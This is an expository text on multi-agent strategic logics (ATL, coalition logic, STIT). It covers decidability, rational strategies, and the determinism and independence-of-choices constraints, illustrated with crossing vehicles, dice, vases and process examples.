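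All these results assume that every agent sees the whole state. If agents see only part of it, an agent's strategy must give the same action after any two histories the agent can't tell apart. If agents also have unlimited memory, ATL model checking is undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

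Dima and Ţiplea turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a structure with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can keep a proposition "ok" true forever if and only if the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts. Agent 3's choices create branches that represent the cells of the machine's tape. Agents 1 and 2 each see only one proposition, so each cannot tell some branches apart and must act the same way in them. This carries information between neighbouring cells, and the two agents can keep "ok" true only by simulating the machine correctly. An algorithm for ATL would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

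Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

- **One agent per coalition:** Alur and colleagues show that the problem is then complete for exponential time.
- **Memoryless strategies:** the problem is in a class just above NP, called Δ₂ᴾ, and complete for it. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the algorithm, which guesses a strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy never uses, and runs an ordinary CTL check on what remains.
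- **Ranked observers:** Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove decidability for cases where the agents' observations form a hierarchy, so that each agent sees at least as much as the next.

### Preferences, knowledge and chance

The model leaves out preferences, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ can be true because of a poor strategy, such as waiting forever to avoid a crash. Li and colleagues use their rankings of futures to define a second operator that allows only strategies that are not *dominated*. A strategy is dominated if another strategy is better for the agent whatever the others do. Under this restriction, v1 can still avoid a crash in the next step and still cannot ensure that it crosses.

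A coalition's ability also assumes that its members follow the same plan. Both vehicles can get across if v1 goes first or if v2 goes first, but they crash if each follows the plan in which it goes first. The formula ⟨⟨v1, v2⟩⟩F both is still true, because the definition requires only that some pair of strategies works.

ATL has no measure of how well a strategy performs, such as its energy use or output. Najib adds one by attaching numbers to states and requiring a strategy to keep their long-run average above a threshold. In the warehouse, each delivery earns 4 points for the bay it came from, and each failed attempt takes 1 point from each bay. If traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, the robots can guarantee each bay an average of 1/3 of a point per step by alternating, and no strategy can guarantee both bays more.

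When agents observe only part of the state, we must decide whether an agent has to know that its strategy works. Suppose fog prevents v1 from telling "nobody" from "only v2", and the state is "only v2". Moving would get v1 across, so v1 can force its crossing on what He and colleagues call the *objective* reading. On the *subjective* reading it cannot, because the same strategy would also have to work from "nobody", where moving may cause a crash.

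Finally, strategies in ATL don't use chance. Bordais and colleagues discuss a repeated form of matching pennies in which one player wins as soon as the coins differ. No fixed plan guarantees a win, since the opponent might match it every time. But a player who tosses a fair coin at each step wins with probability 1.

Randomising also helps v1 at the crossing. Suppose v1 moves with a small probability ε at each step while the state is "nobody", and also moves once v2 is across. If v2 never moves, v1 eventually crosses. If v2 moves, v1 moves in the same step with probability only ε, and otherwise crosses afterwards. So v1 gets across with probability at least 1 − ε, as long as v2 cannot see v1's choice before making its own. v1 can make the risk arbitrarily small but cannot remove it, and ⟨⟨v1⟩⟩F (v1 across) remains false.

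## Determinism: one outcome for each joint action

Determinism is the constraint that each executable joint action of all the agents leads to exactly one next state. This does not make the future predictable, since two vehicles with two actions each can reach four different next states from "nobody". But the model assumes that which of the four comes next depends only on the vehicles' choices, not on ice, wind or luck.

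### One strategy each, one play

Once every agent has chosen a strategy, only one computation, or *play*, can follow, because each joint action along the way leads to a single next state. Li and colleagues rely on this when they use preferences to compare strategies. At each state, each agent ranks all the plays that start there. The ranking can include ties, but it has to compare every pair of plays. At the crossing, each vehicle prefers plays in which it crosses to plays in which it never crosses, and it ranks plays with a crash last.

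An agent chooses a strategy, but its preferences rank plays. Determinism connects the two because one strategy for each agent produces a single play. One strategy *dominates* another if the agent strictly prefers the play it yields, whatever strategies the other agents follow. At "only v2", for example, moving at once dominates waiting forever.

The result is different at "nobody", where no strategy dominates waiting forever. The obvious alternative is to wait for v2 to cross and then follow. This is better if v2 ever moves, but if v2 also waits forever, both strategies yield the same play, so v1 cannot rank one above the other. No other strategy dominates waiting forever either, because v1 cannot guarantee that it gets across. The test is designed to rule out a strategy only if another one beats it in every case, so that an agent can apply it without guessing what the others will choose.

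Without determinism, this test would be incomplete. Suppose the road is icy, and moving at "only v2" takes v1 either across or into a ditch, which v1 likes less than waiting. Moving could then lead to either of two plays, one better than waiting and one worse. A ranking of single plays isn't enough to compare that pair with the single play in which v1 waits, so the modeller would have to add something, such as probabilities or a rule for judging a strategy by its worst play.

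### What preferences add to the logic

Li and colleagues write ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗ for the operator that bars members of A from following dominated strategies. Adding it to ATL gives the logic R-ATL, and adding it to coalition logic gives R-CL.

The preferences belong to individuals, not coalitions. At "nobody", no strategy dominates moving at once, since moving gives a vehicle its best result if the other waits. The joint strategy in which both vehicles move and crash therefore counts as "rational". Li and colleagues point this out and plan to add group preferences.

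Their main results concern how much harder the logics become. They translate the new operators into the old ones by adding a proposition rat_i for each agent i, meaning "agent i is rational". The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗ X φ becomes the claim that A can force the next state to satisfy φ and rat_i for every i in A. For R-ATL, the translation works only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that an agent doesn't change its ranking of two plays as it moves along them. An agent with unstable preferences might have a rational plan to keep p true forever, but find the rest of the plan irrational one step later. R-CL covers only the next step, so it doesn't need this condition.

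Because of the translation, testing whether a formula is true in some model has no higher complexity than before. It is complete for exponential time in R-ATL with stable preferences and for polynomial space in R-CL. Li and colleagues also give a complete set of axioms for R-CL.

Model checking is harder in general, because a direct test for dominance must compare exponentially large sets of strategies. Li and colleagues avoid this by restricting the problem to *short-sighted* preferences, under which an agent cares only about the next state. A model checker can then compare single actions instead of whole strategies and run in polynomial time.

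### Whatever can happen, the agents can force

Determinism also connects what is possible with what the agents can bring about. If φ is possible in the next state, the grand coalition can force φ. With AG for the set of all agents, the law is:

¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ → ⟨⟨AG⟩⟩X φ

The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ means that φ is false in every possible next state. Its negation therefore means that φ is true in at least one. Pauly made this law an axiom of coalition logic, and Li and Ju call it AG-maximality. The proof is short:

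1. Suppose φ is true at a state v that can come next after w.
2. Every transition belongs to a joint action, so some joint action δ leads from w to v.
3. By determinism, v is the only outcome of δ.
4. If every agent carries out its part of δ, the next state is v, and φ is true there.

The converse holds even without determinism. A joint action that forces φ has at least one outcome, and φ is true in that outcome, so φ is possible.

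Li and Ju also give a version that covers smaller coalitions:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩X (φ ∨ ψ) → (⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ∨ ⟨⟨AG⟩⟩X ψ)

Suppose A has an action that guarantees "φ or ψ". If φ is true in all the action's outcomes, A can force φ. Otherwise φ is false in some outcome, so ψ is true there. By determinism, some joint action of all the agents leads to that outcome and no other, so the grand coalition can force ψ. For example, if v1 waits in state "nobody", the next state is "nobody" or "only v2". v1 alone cannot force "nobody", so the two vehicles together can force "only v2".

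These laws mean that the listed agents together determine the next state. For any statement about that state, the grand coalition can make it true or make it false. A modeller who lists only two vehicles as agents has assumed that no third party, weather or mechanical fault affects what happens at the crossing. If a crash is possible in the model, the two vehicles can cause one by acting together.

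The law fails for rational strategies. Suppose a single agent can bring about a state where it gets paid or one where it doesn't, and it always prefers the plays with payment. Not getting paid is possible, but every strategy that leads there is dominated, so no coalition could rationally bring it about.

The law is also slightly weaker than determinism. Suppose that when both vehicles move at "nobody", they never crash, but either one might get through first. The joint action (Move, Move) then has two outcomes, "only v1" and "only v2". The law still holds, because the vehicles can reach each of those states for certain by having one move while the other waits. Li and Ju leave open exactly how their axioms correspond to the three constraints.

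### Dice and a tilted table

Li and Ju give a simple case where the law fails. Two players, a and b, each throw a die at the same time, and the higher number wins. Each player's only action is to throw, so there is only one joint action, but it has three possible outcomes: a wins, b wins, or they tie. Player a might win, but the two players cannot force that outcome, even if both want it.

One way to restore determinism is to give each player six actions, from "throw a 1" to "throw a 6", so that each of the 36 combinations has one result. But this lets the players choose their throws, which they cannot do in the real game. Player a could choose to throw a 6 and be certain not to lose.

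Li and Ju take another example from the logician Marek Sergot. An agent a can tilt a table that has a vase on it. If a tilts the table, the vase may stay on it, fall without breaking, or fall and break. The agent can make sure the vase doesn't break, by leaving the table level, but cannot make sure it does. Since a is the only agent in the model, a deterministic structure would not allow this asymmetry.

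A logician can drop the determinism constraint, as Boudou and Lorini did. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025) also lists Jiang and Naumov, who used non-deterministic models in coalition logic, and Royakkers and Hughes, who used them in a logic of programs and actions. A modeller who wants to keep the standard logic has to find another source for the variation in outcomes.

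### Adding the environment as an agent

Li and Ju suggest adding a new agent, e, to represent the environment. The environment here covers nature, people the modeller doesn't know about, and people the modeller has chosen to ignore. Its moves serve as an index of the possible outcomes. Start with a structure that satisfies the other two constraints, and let m be the largest number of outcomes that any joint action has. The construction then goes as follows:

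1. Give e the moves 1 to m at every state.
2. For each state and each executable joint action δ of the original agents, list the outcomes as v₁, …, v_k.
3. If the original agents choose δ and e chooses j, let the next state be v_j. If j is greater than k, let it be v_k.

For the vase, m is 3, and the result looks like this:

| | e chooses 1 | e chooses 2 | e chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a leaves the table level** | nothing changes | nothing changes | nothing changes |
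| **a tilts the table** | vase stays on the table | vase falls, intact | vase falls and breaks |

Each cell contains one state, so determinism holds. The second half of step 3 preserves independence by repeating entries in the first row. Without these repeated entries, e could choose 3 only when a was tilting the table.

The construction does not change what any coalition of the original agents can force. In the original structure, a coalition's actions guarantee φ if φ is true for every choice by the other agents and every outcome that could follow. In the new structure, they guarantee φ if φ is true for every choice by the other agents and every move by e. These conditions are the same because, for each joint action of the original agents, e's moves from 1 to m produce exactly the original outcomes. This also holds over many steps, because a strategy depends only on the history of states,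 and both structures allow the same histories.

The grand coalition now includes e. The formula ⟨⟨a, e⟩⟩X broken is true, as the law requires, while ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X broken is still false. In the new model, "all the agents together can break the vase" therefore means only that the vase might break. Li and Ju regard the result as essentially coalition logic, although the language has an extra agent.

Dominance is more delicate, because it compares two strategies against the *same* strategy of the environment. The numbering of outcomes can then affect the answer, even though it has no effect on what coalitions can force. Suppose an agent chooses between two boxes. Box X contains 1 or 3 coins, and box Y contains 2 or 4. Two ways of numbering the outcomes are:

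| | Numbering 1: e chooses 1 | Numbering 1: e chooses 2 | Numbering 2: e chooses 1 | Numbering 2: e chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Box X** | 1 coin | 3 coins | 1 coin | 3 coins |
| **Box Y** | 2 coins | 4 coins | 4 coins | 2 coins |

Under the first numbering, Y is better whichever move e makes, so Y dominates X. Under the second, X is better if e chooses 2, so neither dominates the other.

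Sometimes the modeller has a reason to pair outcomes in a particular way. If e's moves are "rain" and "no rain", it makes sense to compare carrying an umbrella in the rain with leaving it at home in the same rain. If there is no such reason, e can have a separate move for every way of assigning an outcome to each joint action. In the box example, e then has four moves, one for each pairing, and neither box dominates the other. However, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of joint actions.

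### Does nature do anything?

Li and Ju also object to the environment agent. They accept that we can sometimes think of nature as acting, for example when it makes rain. But in another of Sergot's examples, an agent throws a vase out of a window and the vase happens to break. They argue that it seems strange to think nature did something that contributed to the break.

This objection doesn't affect what the original agents can force, since the construction preserves that, but it does matter for questions of responsibility. With e in the model, the vase breaks because of a joint action by the thrower and the environment, so nature becomes one of the agents that broke it. Without e, the standard STIT operator gives the equally awkward answer that nobody broke the vase, because an agent sees to it that the vase breaks only if its action guarantees the break, and throwing the vase did not guarantee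 it.

Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, looks for an account of responsibility that doesn't need nature as an agent. The idea is that an agent's responsibility for an outcome depends on whether, with everyone else's actions held fixed, the agent could have made certain that it didn't happen. Suppose agent a threw a vase, agent b did nothing, and the vase broke. Agent a is responsible, because the vase would certainly have stayed whole if a had kept hold of it. Agent b is not, because b could not have guaranteed that the vase would survive a's throw.

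The test also works when nature plausibly does act. If agent a moves the vase outside and rain ruins it, a is responsible, because a could have left it indoors. However, Sergot finds that the test gives the right answers only if the agents' actions don't causally depend on one another. In one example, a person jumps from a building and an onlooker screams. If the model allows the scream only when the person jumps, one version of the test counts the onlooker as partly responsible for the death.

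### Describing actions more finely

Li and Ju mention another possible reply, that the actions may be too coarse. "Tilt the table" covers many different movements, and if the modeller replaced it with actions that specified the angle and speed, each might have only one result. Li and Ju make this point about two people trying to get through a narrow doorway, where the outcome could depend on exactly how each one tries.

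This restores determinism, but it can overstate what the agent controls, as it did with the dice. If one of the finer actions is "tilt at exactly the angle that breaks the vase", then in the model agent a can break the vase at will. That is reasonable for a precise robot arm, but not for a person who bumps into the table.

A modeller could instead add the missing detail to the state, such as how firmly the vase stands. Each tilt would then have one result at each state. But agent a may be unable to see how firmly the vase stands, in which case it has no strategy that it knows will break the vase. Because the agent is now uncertain about the state, the model needs imperfect information, which makes strategic ability much harder to check.

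### Probabilities instead of sets

In a *stochastic* concurrent game structure, each joint action has a probability distribution over next states, rather than just a set of possible next states. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic structure as the special case in which every distribution assigns probability 1 to one state.

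The matching logic is probabilistic ATL, in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^(≥d) ψ is true if A has a strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least d, whatever strategies the others use. With two fair dice, a wins in 15 of the 36 combinations, b wins in 15, and 6 are ties. So ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩^(≥5/12) X (a wins) is true, and it would be false for any threshold above 5/12. The law about the grand coalition still holds in a weaker form. If φ is possible next, all the agents together can give it a probability above zero, whereas under determinism they can give it a probability of 1.

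Kurpiewski and colleagues apply this logic to Perun, an 11.5-metre suborbital rocket that carries scientific experiments as high as 150 kilometres. Their model uses flight data and treats the weather as random. They want to know, for example, whether the control system can keep the rocket within safe bounds with at least a given probability, and when it should shut down the engine. Ordinary ATL would require the rocket to stay safe on every possible path, so a single gust, however unlikely, could violate that requirement.

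Ignoring the probabilities turns a stochastic structure back into one with sets of outcomes. Kurpiewski and colleagues do this by counting every transition with a probability above zero as possible. This can change whether a formula is true, even when the probability of reaching the goal is 1. Suppose the dice players throw again after every tie. Someone eventually wins with probability 1, but an endless run of ties is still a possible path, so ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F (someone wins) is false in the set version.

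An environment agent e has the same effect, because it could choose a tie every time. ATL treats the agents outside a coalition as opponents, so adding e means assuming that every random outcome might go against the coalition. This is sensible when the probabilities are unknown, but too pessimistic for fair dice. A fairness constraint could exclude the endless ties without specifying any probabilities.

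### Random choices and random outcomes

Determinism forbids random outcomes, but it allows agents to choose at random. When v1 decides by chance whether to move at "nobody", it is uncertain which joint action will occur, but each joint action still has one next state. Standard ATL doesn't use random strategies because of how it defines a strategy, but the structure permits them.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010), in *Randomness for Free*, show that random choices can sometimes replace random outcomes. They study games between two players with opposite goals. Suppose that at some state, chance picks one of n next states, s₀ to s_(n−1), each with probability 1/n. They replace this state with one where each player names a whole number from 0 to n − 1 at the same time. If the numbers are i and j, the next state is the one numbered (i + j) mod n, which is the remainder when i + j is divided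 by n. For n = 4, the table is:

| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **i = 0** | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| **i = 1** | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₀ |
| **i = 2** | s₂ | s₃ | s₀ | s₁ |
| **i = 3** | s₃ | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |

Every state appears once in each row and once in each column, so a player who names a number uniformly at random gives each state probability 1/n, whatever the other player does. Since either player can enforce the original probabilities, neither can gain by trying to bias the result. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that player 1 can guarantee a given probability of winning in the new game exactly when it could in the old one.

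The method handles unequal probabilities by listing some states more than once. To replace the dice, the players can each name a number from 0 to 11, divide the sum by 12 and take the remainder. Player a wins on remainders 0 to 4, player b wins on 5 to 9, and 10 and 11 are ties. If either player chooses at random, the probabilities are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, as with real dice.

The replacement preserves what each player can achieve *against* the other, but it changes what they can achieve together. The new game is deterministic, so the law about the grand coalition applies to it, and the two players jointly control a result that used to depend on the dice. If both want a to win, for example, they can agree that each will name 0. A modeller who cares about cooperation or collusion therefore cannot treat the two games as equivalent.

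The method also depends on simultaneous choice. If a named a number first and b could see it, b could choose the result. Chatterjee and colleagues show that no other construction avoids this problem in turn-based games where both players see everything. When such a game is deterministic, the best probability of winning that a player can guarantee is always 0 or 1, whereas a single coin toss can make it 1/2. Taking turns does work if the second player cannot see the first number.

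## Independence of choices: every combination can be carried out

Under determinism, a joint action never has more than one next state. Independence of choices ensures that it has at least one, provided that each agent can choose its part individually:

if δ(i) ∈ C_i(w) for every agent i, then R_δ(w) ≠ ∅.

Li and colleagues explain independence to mean that agents never lose choices because of what other agents choose. A game matrix always has this property, because every combination of row and column has an entry. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (Li and Ju, 2024) gives rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma as examples where the constraint holds, since neither player's action interferes with the other's.

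Li and Ju state the constraint for coalitions. If two coalitions share no members and each has an available joint action, the combined coalition can carry out both together. This is equivalent to the version for individual agents. To derive the coalition version from the individual one, suppose everyone outside the two coalitions picks any action from their choice sets. Every agent then has an action it can choose individually, so the agents can carry out the whole combination, including the two coalitions' parts. The coalition version implies the individual one because we can start with one agent's action and add the others one at a time.

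With independence, any action available to a coalition is compatible with every action available to the remaining agents. In the general model that Li and Ju use, which has none of the three constraints, it is only guaranteed to be compatible with at least one.

### Why strategies need it

ATL defines strategies one agent at a time, and nothing in the definition of v1's strategies refers to v2's.

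Independence guarantees that any combination of strategies, one for each agent, gives a joint action with an outcome at each step. Without it, determinism and neverending interaction would not ensure that every combination produces a play.

Suppose we delete the row for (Move, Move) at "nobody". Each vehicle still has the strategy of moving immediately, but if both follow it, no play results. Dominance is then undefined, because one of the plays it compares is missing.

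In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if A has a strategy whose outcomes all satisfy ψ. A strategy with no outcomes meets this condition for any ψ, so the two vehicles could "force" even a contradiction by both moving.

### The condition in STIT logic

STIT logicians used the same constraint before concurrent game structures existed. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) traces the original theory to papers by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, which led to their 2001 book. *Logics of agency* (EASSS, 2018), slides from a summer school on agent systems, credits Franz von Kutschera with having such models as early as 1986.

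These models start with a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A *history* is one complete course of events, past and future, and H_m is the set of histories that pass through moment m. At each moment m, an agent's choices divide H_m so that every history in it belongs to exactly one choice. In one of Canavotto's examples, Alice picks the ace of spades from 52 cards lying face up on a table. Her choice is the set of all histories in which she picks that card. These histories can differ in which card her opponent picks and whether her neighbour rings the doorbell.

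To state the condition, we need a *selection function* at m, which is a function s that gives each agent i one of its choices at m. Independence of agents requires that, for every moment m and every selection function s at m,

⋂ᵢ s(i) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers all the agents. However we pick one choice for each agent, at least one history belongs to all of them. For two agents, we can picture H_m as a grid, with one agent's choices as rows and the other's as columns. The condition is that no cell of the grid is empty.

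Checking agents in pairs is not enough when there are three or more. If a lift holds two people, any two of three people can step in together, but all three cannot. In *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic*, Ciuni and Lorini give a version of the condition for models made of points and relations, and they too require that the choices overlap when one is taken from every agent.

In alternating transition systems, the chosen sets must share exactly one state. In STIT they must share at least one history but can share more, so STIT has independence without determinism. Canavotto describes how Broersen, Herzig and Troquard translated coalition logic into STIT. They had to add to the standard STIT theory the assumptions that time moves in steps without end and that the choices of all the agents together settle the next moment. They did not have to add independence, because STIT already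 had it.

### No agent can make another act

Independence limits what one agent can do to another within a single moment. Let [i]φ mean that agent i sees to it that φ, which is true in a history if φ is true in every history belonging to i's current choice. Let □φ mean that φ is settled, or true in every history through the moment, and let ◇φ mean that φ is true in at least one of them. Xu's axiom for independence is then:

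(◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ)

If each agent can see to its own result, all of them can do so at once. Canavotto notes that, as Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard proved, other principles can replace this axiom. One consequence is that if agent 1 sees to it that agent 2 sees to it that φ, then φ was settled anyway:

[1][2]φ → □φ

The proof uses the grid:

1. Suppose [1][2]φ is true in the actual history, and take any other history h through the same moment.
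2. By independence, agent 2's choice that contains h overlaps with agent 1's actual choice. Let g be a history in the overlap.
3. Since g belongs to agent 1's actual choice, [2]φ is true in g.
4. Agent 2 makes the same choice in g and in h, so φ is true in h.

Since h could be any history, φ is settled. This is why Canavotto calls independence a strong assumption. A STIT model can only trivially represent one agent making another do something, or stopping it from doing something, at the same moment.

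Independence also makes reasoning harder. Testing whether a formula of STIT logic without time or group operators is true in some model is NP-complete with one agent, but complete for nondeterministic exponential time with two or more agents, whose choices form a grid.

### Superadditivity

In coalition logic, the matching law is *superadditivity*. For coalitions A and B with no member in common:

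(⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ψ) → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ)

If A can force φ and B can force ψ, together they can force both. The proof is as follows:

1. Let σ_A be an available joint action of A that guarantees φ, and σ_B an available joint action of B that guarantees ψ.
2. No agent belongs to both coalitions, so σ_A and σ_B never give one agent two different actions. By independence, A ∪ B can carry them out together.
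3. Every state that can follow when they do so is also a possible outcome of σ_A, because σ_B is one of the things B might do while A carries out σ_A. So φ is true there.
4. By the same reasoning, every such state is a possible outcome of σ_B, so ψ is true there too.

At the crossing, v1 can wait in state "nobody" to ensure that it neither crosses nor crashes in the next step, and v2 can do the same. If both wait, the next state will be "nobody", which neither vehicle could force alone.

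The coalitions must not overlap, because an agent cannot do two things at once. At "only v2", v1 can force both vehicles to be across by moving, or force the opposite by waiting, but it cannot force both results together.

Step 2 of the proof depends on independence. If we delete the (Move, Move) row again, each vehicle can force its own crossing in one step, because when one moves, the other has to wait. But they cannot both cross in that step, so superadditivity fails. The proof doesn't use determinism, so superadditivity also holds in models with dice or falling vases.

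A similar law holds over many steps. If A has a strategy that keeps φ true forever and B has one that keeps ψ true forever, they can follow both and keep "φ and ψ" true forever. The result is weaker for "eventually". A and B can ensure that φ happens at some time and ψ happens at some time, but not necessarily at the same time.

Li and Ju point out that superadditivity can hold even when independence fails. For example, suppose two agents each have moves 1 and 2. They cannot carry out (2, 2), but the other three combinations all lead to the same state, where each agent has a single move that changes nothing. Independence fails at the start, but superadditivity holds because every coalition can force exactly what is true in that next state. The missing combination makes no difference to what any coalition can force, so no formula of coalition logic can express that it is missing.

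### Disjoint coalitions cannot force contradictory results

Superadditivity implies that two coalitions with no common member can never force a statement and its negation:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ → ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ¬φ

Suppose A could force φ and B could force ¬φ. By superadditivity, A ∪ B could force φ ∧ ¬φ. But a coalition forces something by taking an available joint action, and every such action has at least one outcome. φ ∧ ¬φ would have to be true in that outcome, which is impossible.

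If B contains every agent outside A, this gives half of determinacy, namely that at most one side can have a winning strategy. The other half, that at least one side has a winning strategy, can fail, as in matching pennies, where neither side has one.

The result also applies to goals that take many steps. If A had a strategy that guaranteed ψ and B had one that guaranteed ¬ψ, they could both follow their strategies at once, whatever the other agents did. The resulting play would have to satisfy both ψ and ¬ψ, which is impossible. So if one team of engineers verifies that a door controller can keep a door shut forever, and another verifies that a robot can get through the same door on its own, the teams cannot have used the same model.

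### What independence does not require

The constraint concerns which combinations of choices are possible, not how often they occur. Two drivers may always take turns, so that one moves exactly when the other waits. Their choices are perfectly correlated, but independence of choices still holds as long as they *could* both move. Two copies of one AI model that nearly always choose alike can also satisfy the constraint. Statistical independence is a stronger condition. If each driver moves with a probability above zero and their choices are statistically independent, the probability that both move is the product of the two probabilities, which is also above zero.

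Under this constraint, an agent may still be unable to control the outcome of its action. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* gives an example in which two robots control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision, and robot b can choose to open or close it. All six combinations are possible, but b's choice affects the gate only if a delegates. So b always has two actions but can't guarantee either outcome.

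EASSS gives another example, based on Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Ishmael is on the wharf and can stay there or walk away. Queequeg can do nothing, or he can knock Ishmael out and drag him aboard the ship. In one of the model's histories, Ishmael chooses to walk away and Queequeg drags him aboard. Independence guarantees that Ishmael can make either choice whatever Queequeg does, but it does not guarantee that he will escape if he chooses to walk away.

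An agent can reduce another agent's options in later states, as the gate controller does when it refuses the train's request to enter. Independence applies to each state separately, so it allows any influence that takes at least one step.

### Three ways for one process to depend on another

The example of processes *a* and *b*, which control the variables x and y respectively, shows how much dependence the constraint allows. In the first version that Alur and colleagues describe ("Free"), *b* can make y true at any time. In the second ("Waiting"), *b* can do so only when x is already true. In the third ("Reacting"), *b* can also do so in the same step in which *a* makes x true.

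The table shows what follows each joint action at the start. "Only x" is the state where x is true and y is false, and the other names work the same way.

| *a* | *b* | Free | Waiting | Reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves x | leaves y | neither | neither | neither |
| leaves x | changes y | only y | *b* lacks this move | neither |
| changes x | leaves y | only x | only x | only x |
| changes x | changes y | both | *b* lacks this move | both |

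All three versions satisfy independence. The gaps in the "Waiting" column do not violate it, because *b* has only one move at the start, and *a* can combine either of its moves with that one. In this version, *b* depends on *a* through the state, since *a* has to change x before *b* gains its second move. In the "Reacting" version, *b* has both moves from the start but depends on *a* through the outcome, since the effect of one of *b*'s moves varies with what *a* does.

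The processes have different powers in each version. At the start of "Free", *b* can force y to be true in the next state. In "Waiting", even *a* and *b* together cannot do this. In "Reacting", *b* can do it only together with *a*.

However, *b* can ensure that x and y stay equal forever in "Reacting", but not in "Free". In "Reacting", if *b* chooses to change y, either both variables change or neither does, so they are equal in the next state. It can repeat this choice until *a* changes x. In "Free", *b* would have to guess what *a* was about to do.

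### Same computations, different powers

In the last two versions of the example, the environment controls y, with either two moves or four. At the start, the four moves work like this:

| | y false | y true | Copy x | Opposite of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* leaves x false** | neither | only y | neither | only y |
| ***a* makes x true** | only x | both | both | only x |

The environment with two moves has only the first two columns. The other two columns contain no new states, so this state has the same four successors with either environment. The two environments also give matching successors at every other state. Where x is true, for example, copying x has the same effect as setting y to true. Since a computation is a sequence of successors, the two structures have the same computations.

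But the "Copy x" column is the only one in which x and y are equal in both rows. Only the environment with four moves can therefore keep the variables equal, and this formula distinguishes the two structures:

⟨⟨env⟩⟩G (x ↔ y)

When the environment has two moves, it is in effect playing matching pennies against *a*. It cannot force the variables to be equal in the next step, and *a* cannot force them to differ.

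The extra moves do not affect what *a* can force. Each row contains the same set of states with or without the last two columns, so each of *a*'s moves gives the same guarantees. In ATL's definition of ability, the antagonist already replies to *a*'s move, so it gains nothing from a move that reacts to *a*. The extra moves matter only when we ask what the environment can force.

The environment can copy a choice made at the same time as its own because it chooses a rule that fixes y for each value x might take. There are two possible values of x and two settings of y for each, which gives 2² = 4 rules. The environment can adopt any of them whatever *a* does, so independence holds. The number of rules grows quickly. If both variables had three possible values, there would be 3³ = 27.

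### Moore and Mealy composition

Engineers distinguish two kinds of machine according to whether they can react within a step. The output of a *Moore machine* depends only on its current state, while the output of a *Mealy machine* also depends on its current input. Alur and colleagues carry this distinction over to game structures. They call a structure *Moore synchronous* if it meets two conditions:

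1. The states are all the combinations ⟨q₁, …, q_k⟩ of local states, with one local state for each agent.
2. Each agent's move determines its own next local state, so that δ(q, j₁, …, j_k) = ⟨δ₁(q, j₁), …, δ_k(q, j_k)⟩.

An agent's next local state can depend on the current state q, including the other agents' parts of it, but not on the moves the others are making now. "Free", "Waiting" and the environment with two moves meet these conditions. "Reacting" and the environment with four moves do not, because a single move can give y different values depending on what *a* does to x. Alur and colleagues call this ability to see another agent's new value first "Mealy-type" power.

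Moore composition is stricter than independence because it gives each agent full control over its own part of the next state. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* describes a related kind of model, in which the outcomes of individual agents' actions determine the outcomes for every coalition. These models suit systems where each agent changes its own component of the state. Coalition logic has the same valid formulas over them as over all standard models.

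The vehicle crossing satisfies independence but is not Moore synchronous. If it were, its states would be all the combinations of the two vehicles' local states. It has five states, and five is prime, so one vehicle would have only one local state. That vehicle's moves could then never affect the next state, but both vehicles' moves affect it at "nobody".

A modeller can make the crossing Moore synchronous by giving each vehicle three local states: before the crossing, inside it and across. A vehicle's first move takes it inside, and its second takes it across unless the other vehicle is also inside. A crash is the state where both vehicles are inside, and neither can leave. Each vehicle now controls its own next position, and the collision affects them one step later.

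Mealy composition needs more care, because two agents cannot always react to each other in the same step. Suppose *a* also had a move that set x to y's next value. If *a* made this move while the environment set y to the opposite of x's next value, the variables would have to be both equal and different. No next state would fit, so independence would fail. If each copied the other, two next states would fit, one with both variables true and one with both false, so determinism would fail. A modeller can avoid both problems by ordering the agents and letting each react only to those before it.

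## Actions that exclude one another

Independence of choices fails when each of two agents can take some action, but they cannot take both actions in the same step. Li and Ju give three simple cases. Two of them, the doorway and the vase, come from Marek Sergot, who had argued against the constraint in work on STIT logic.

- **The chair:** agents a and b are in a room with one chair. Either can sit on it, but they cannot both sit at once.
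- **The doorway:** two agents are in the left-hand of two rooms. Each can stay there or pass into the other room, but the doorway is too narrow for both to pass together.
- **The vase:** a vase can stand in one of three places, called "in", "out" and "over". Agent a can move it between "in" and "out", and agent b can move it between "out" and "over". It now stands at "out", so a can take it one way and b can take it the other, but not in the same step.

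In the chair and doorway examples, two agents compete for a space, but the agents with the vase need not be competing. In Li and Ju's version, it is wrong for the vase to be at "out" when it rains, and neither agent controls the rain. Either agent can make sure the vase is in a permitted place by moving it. Their actions exclude each other even if both only want to obey the rule.

### Conditional availability

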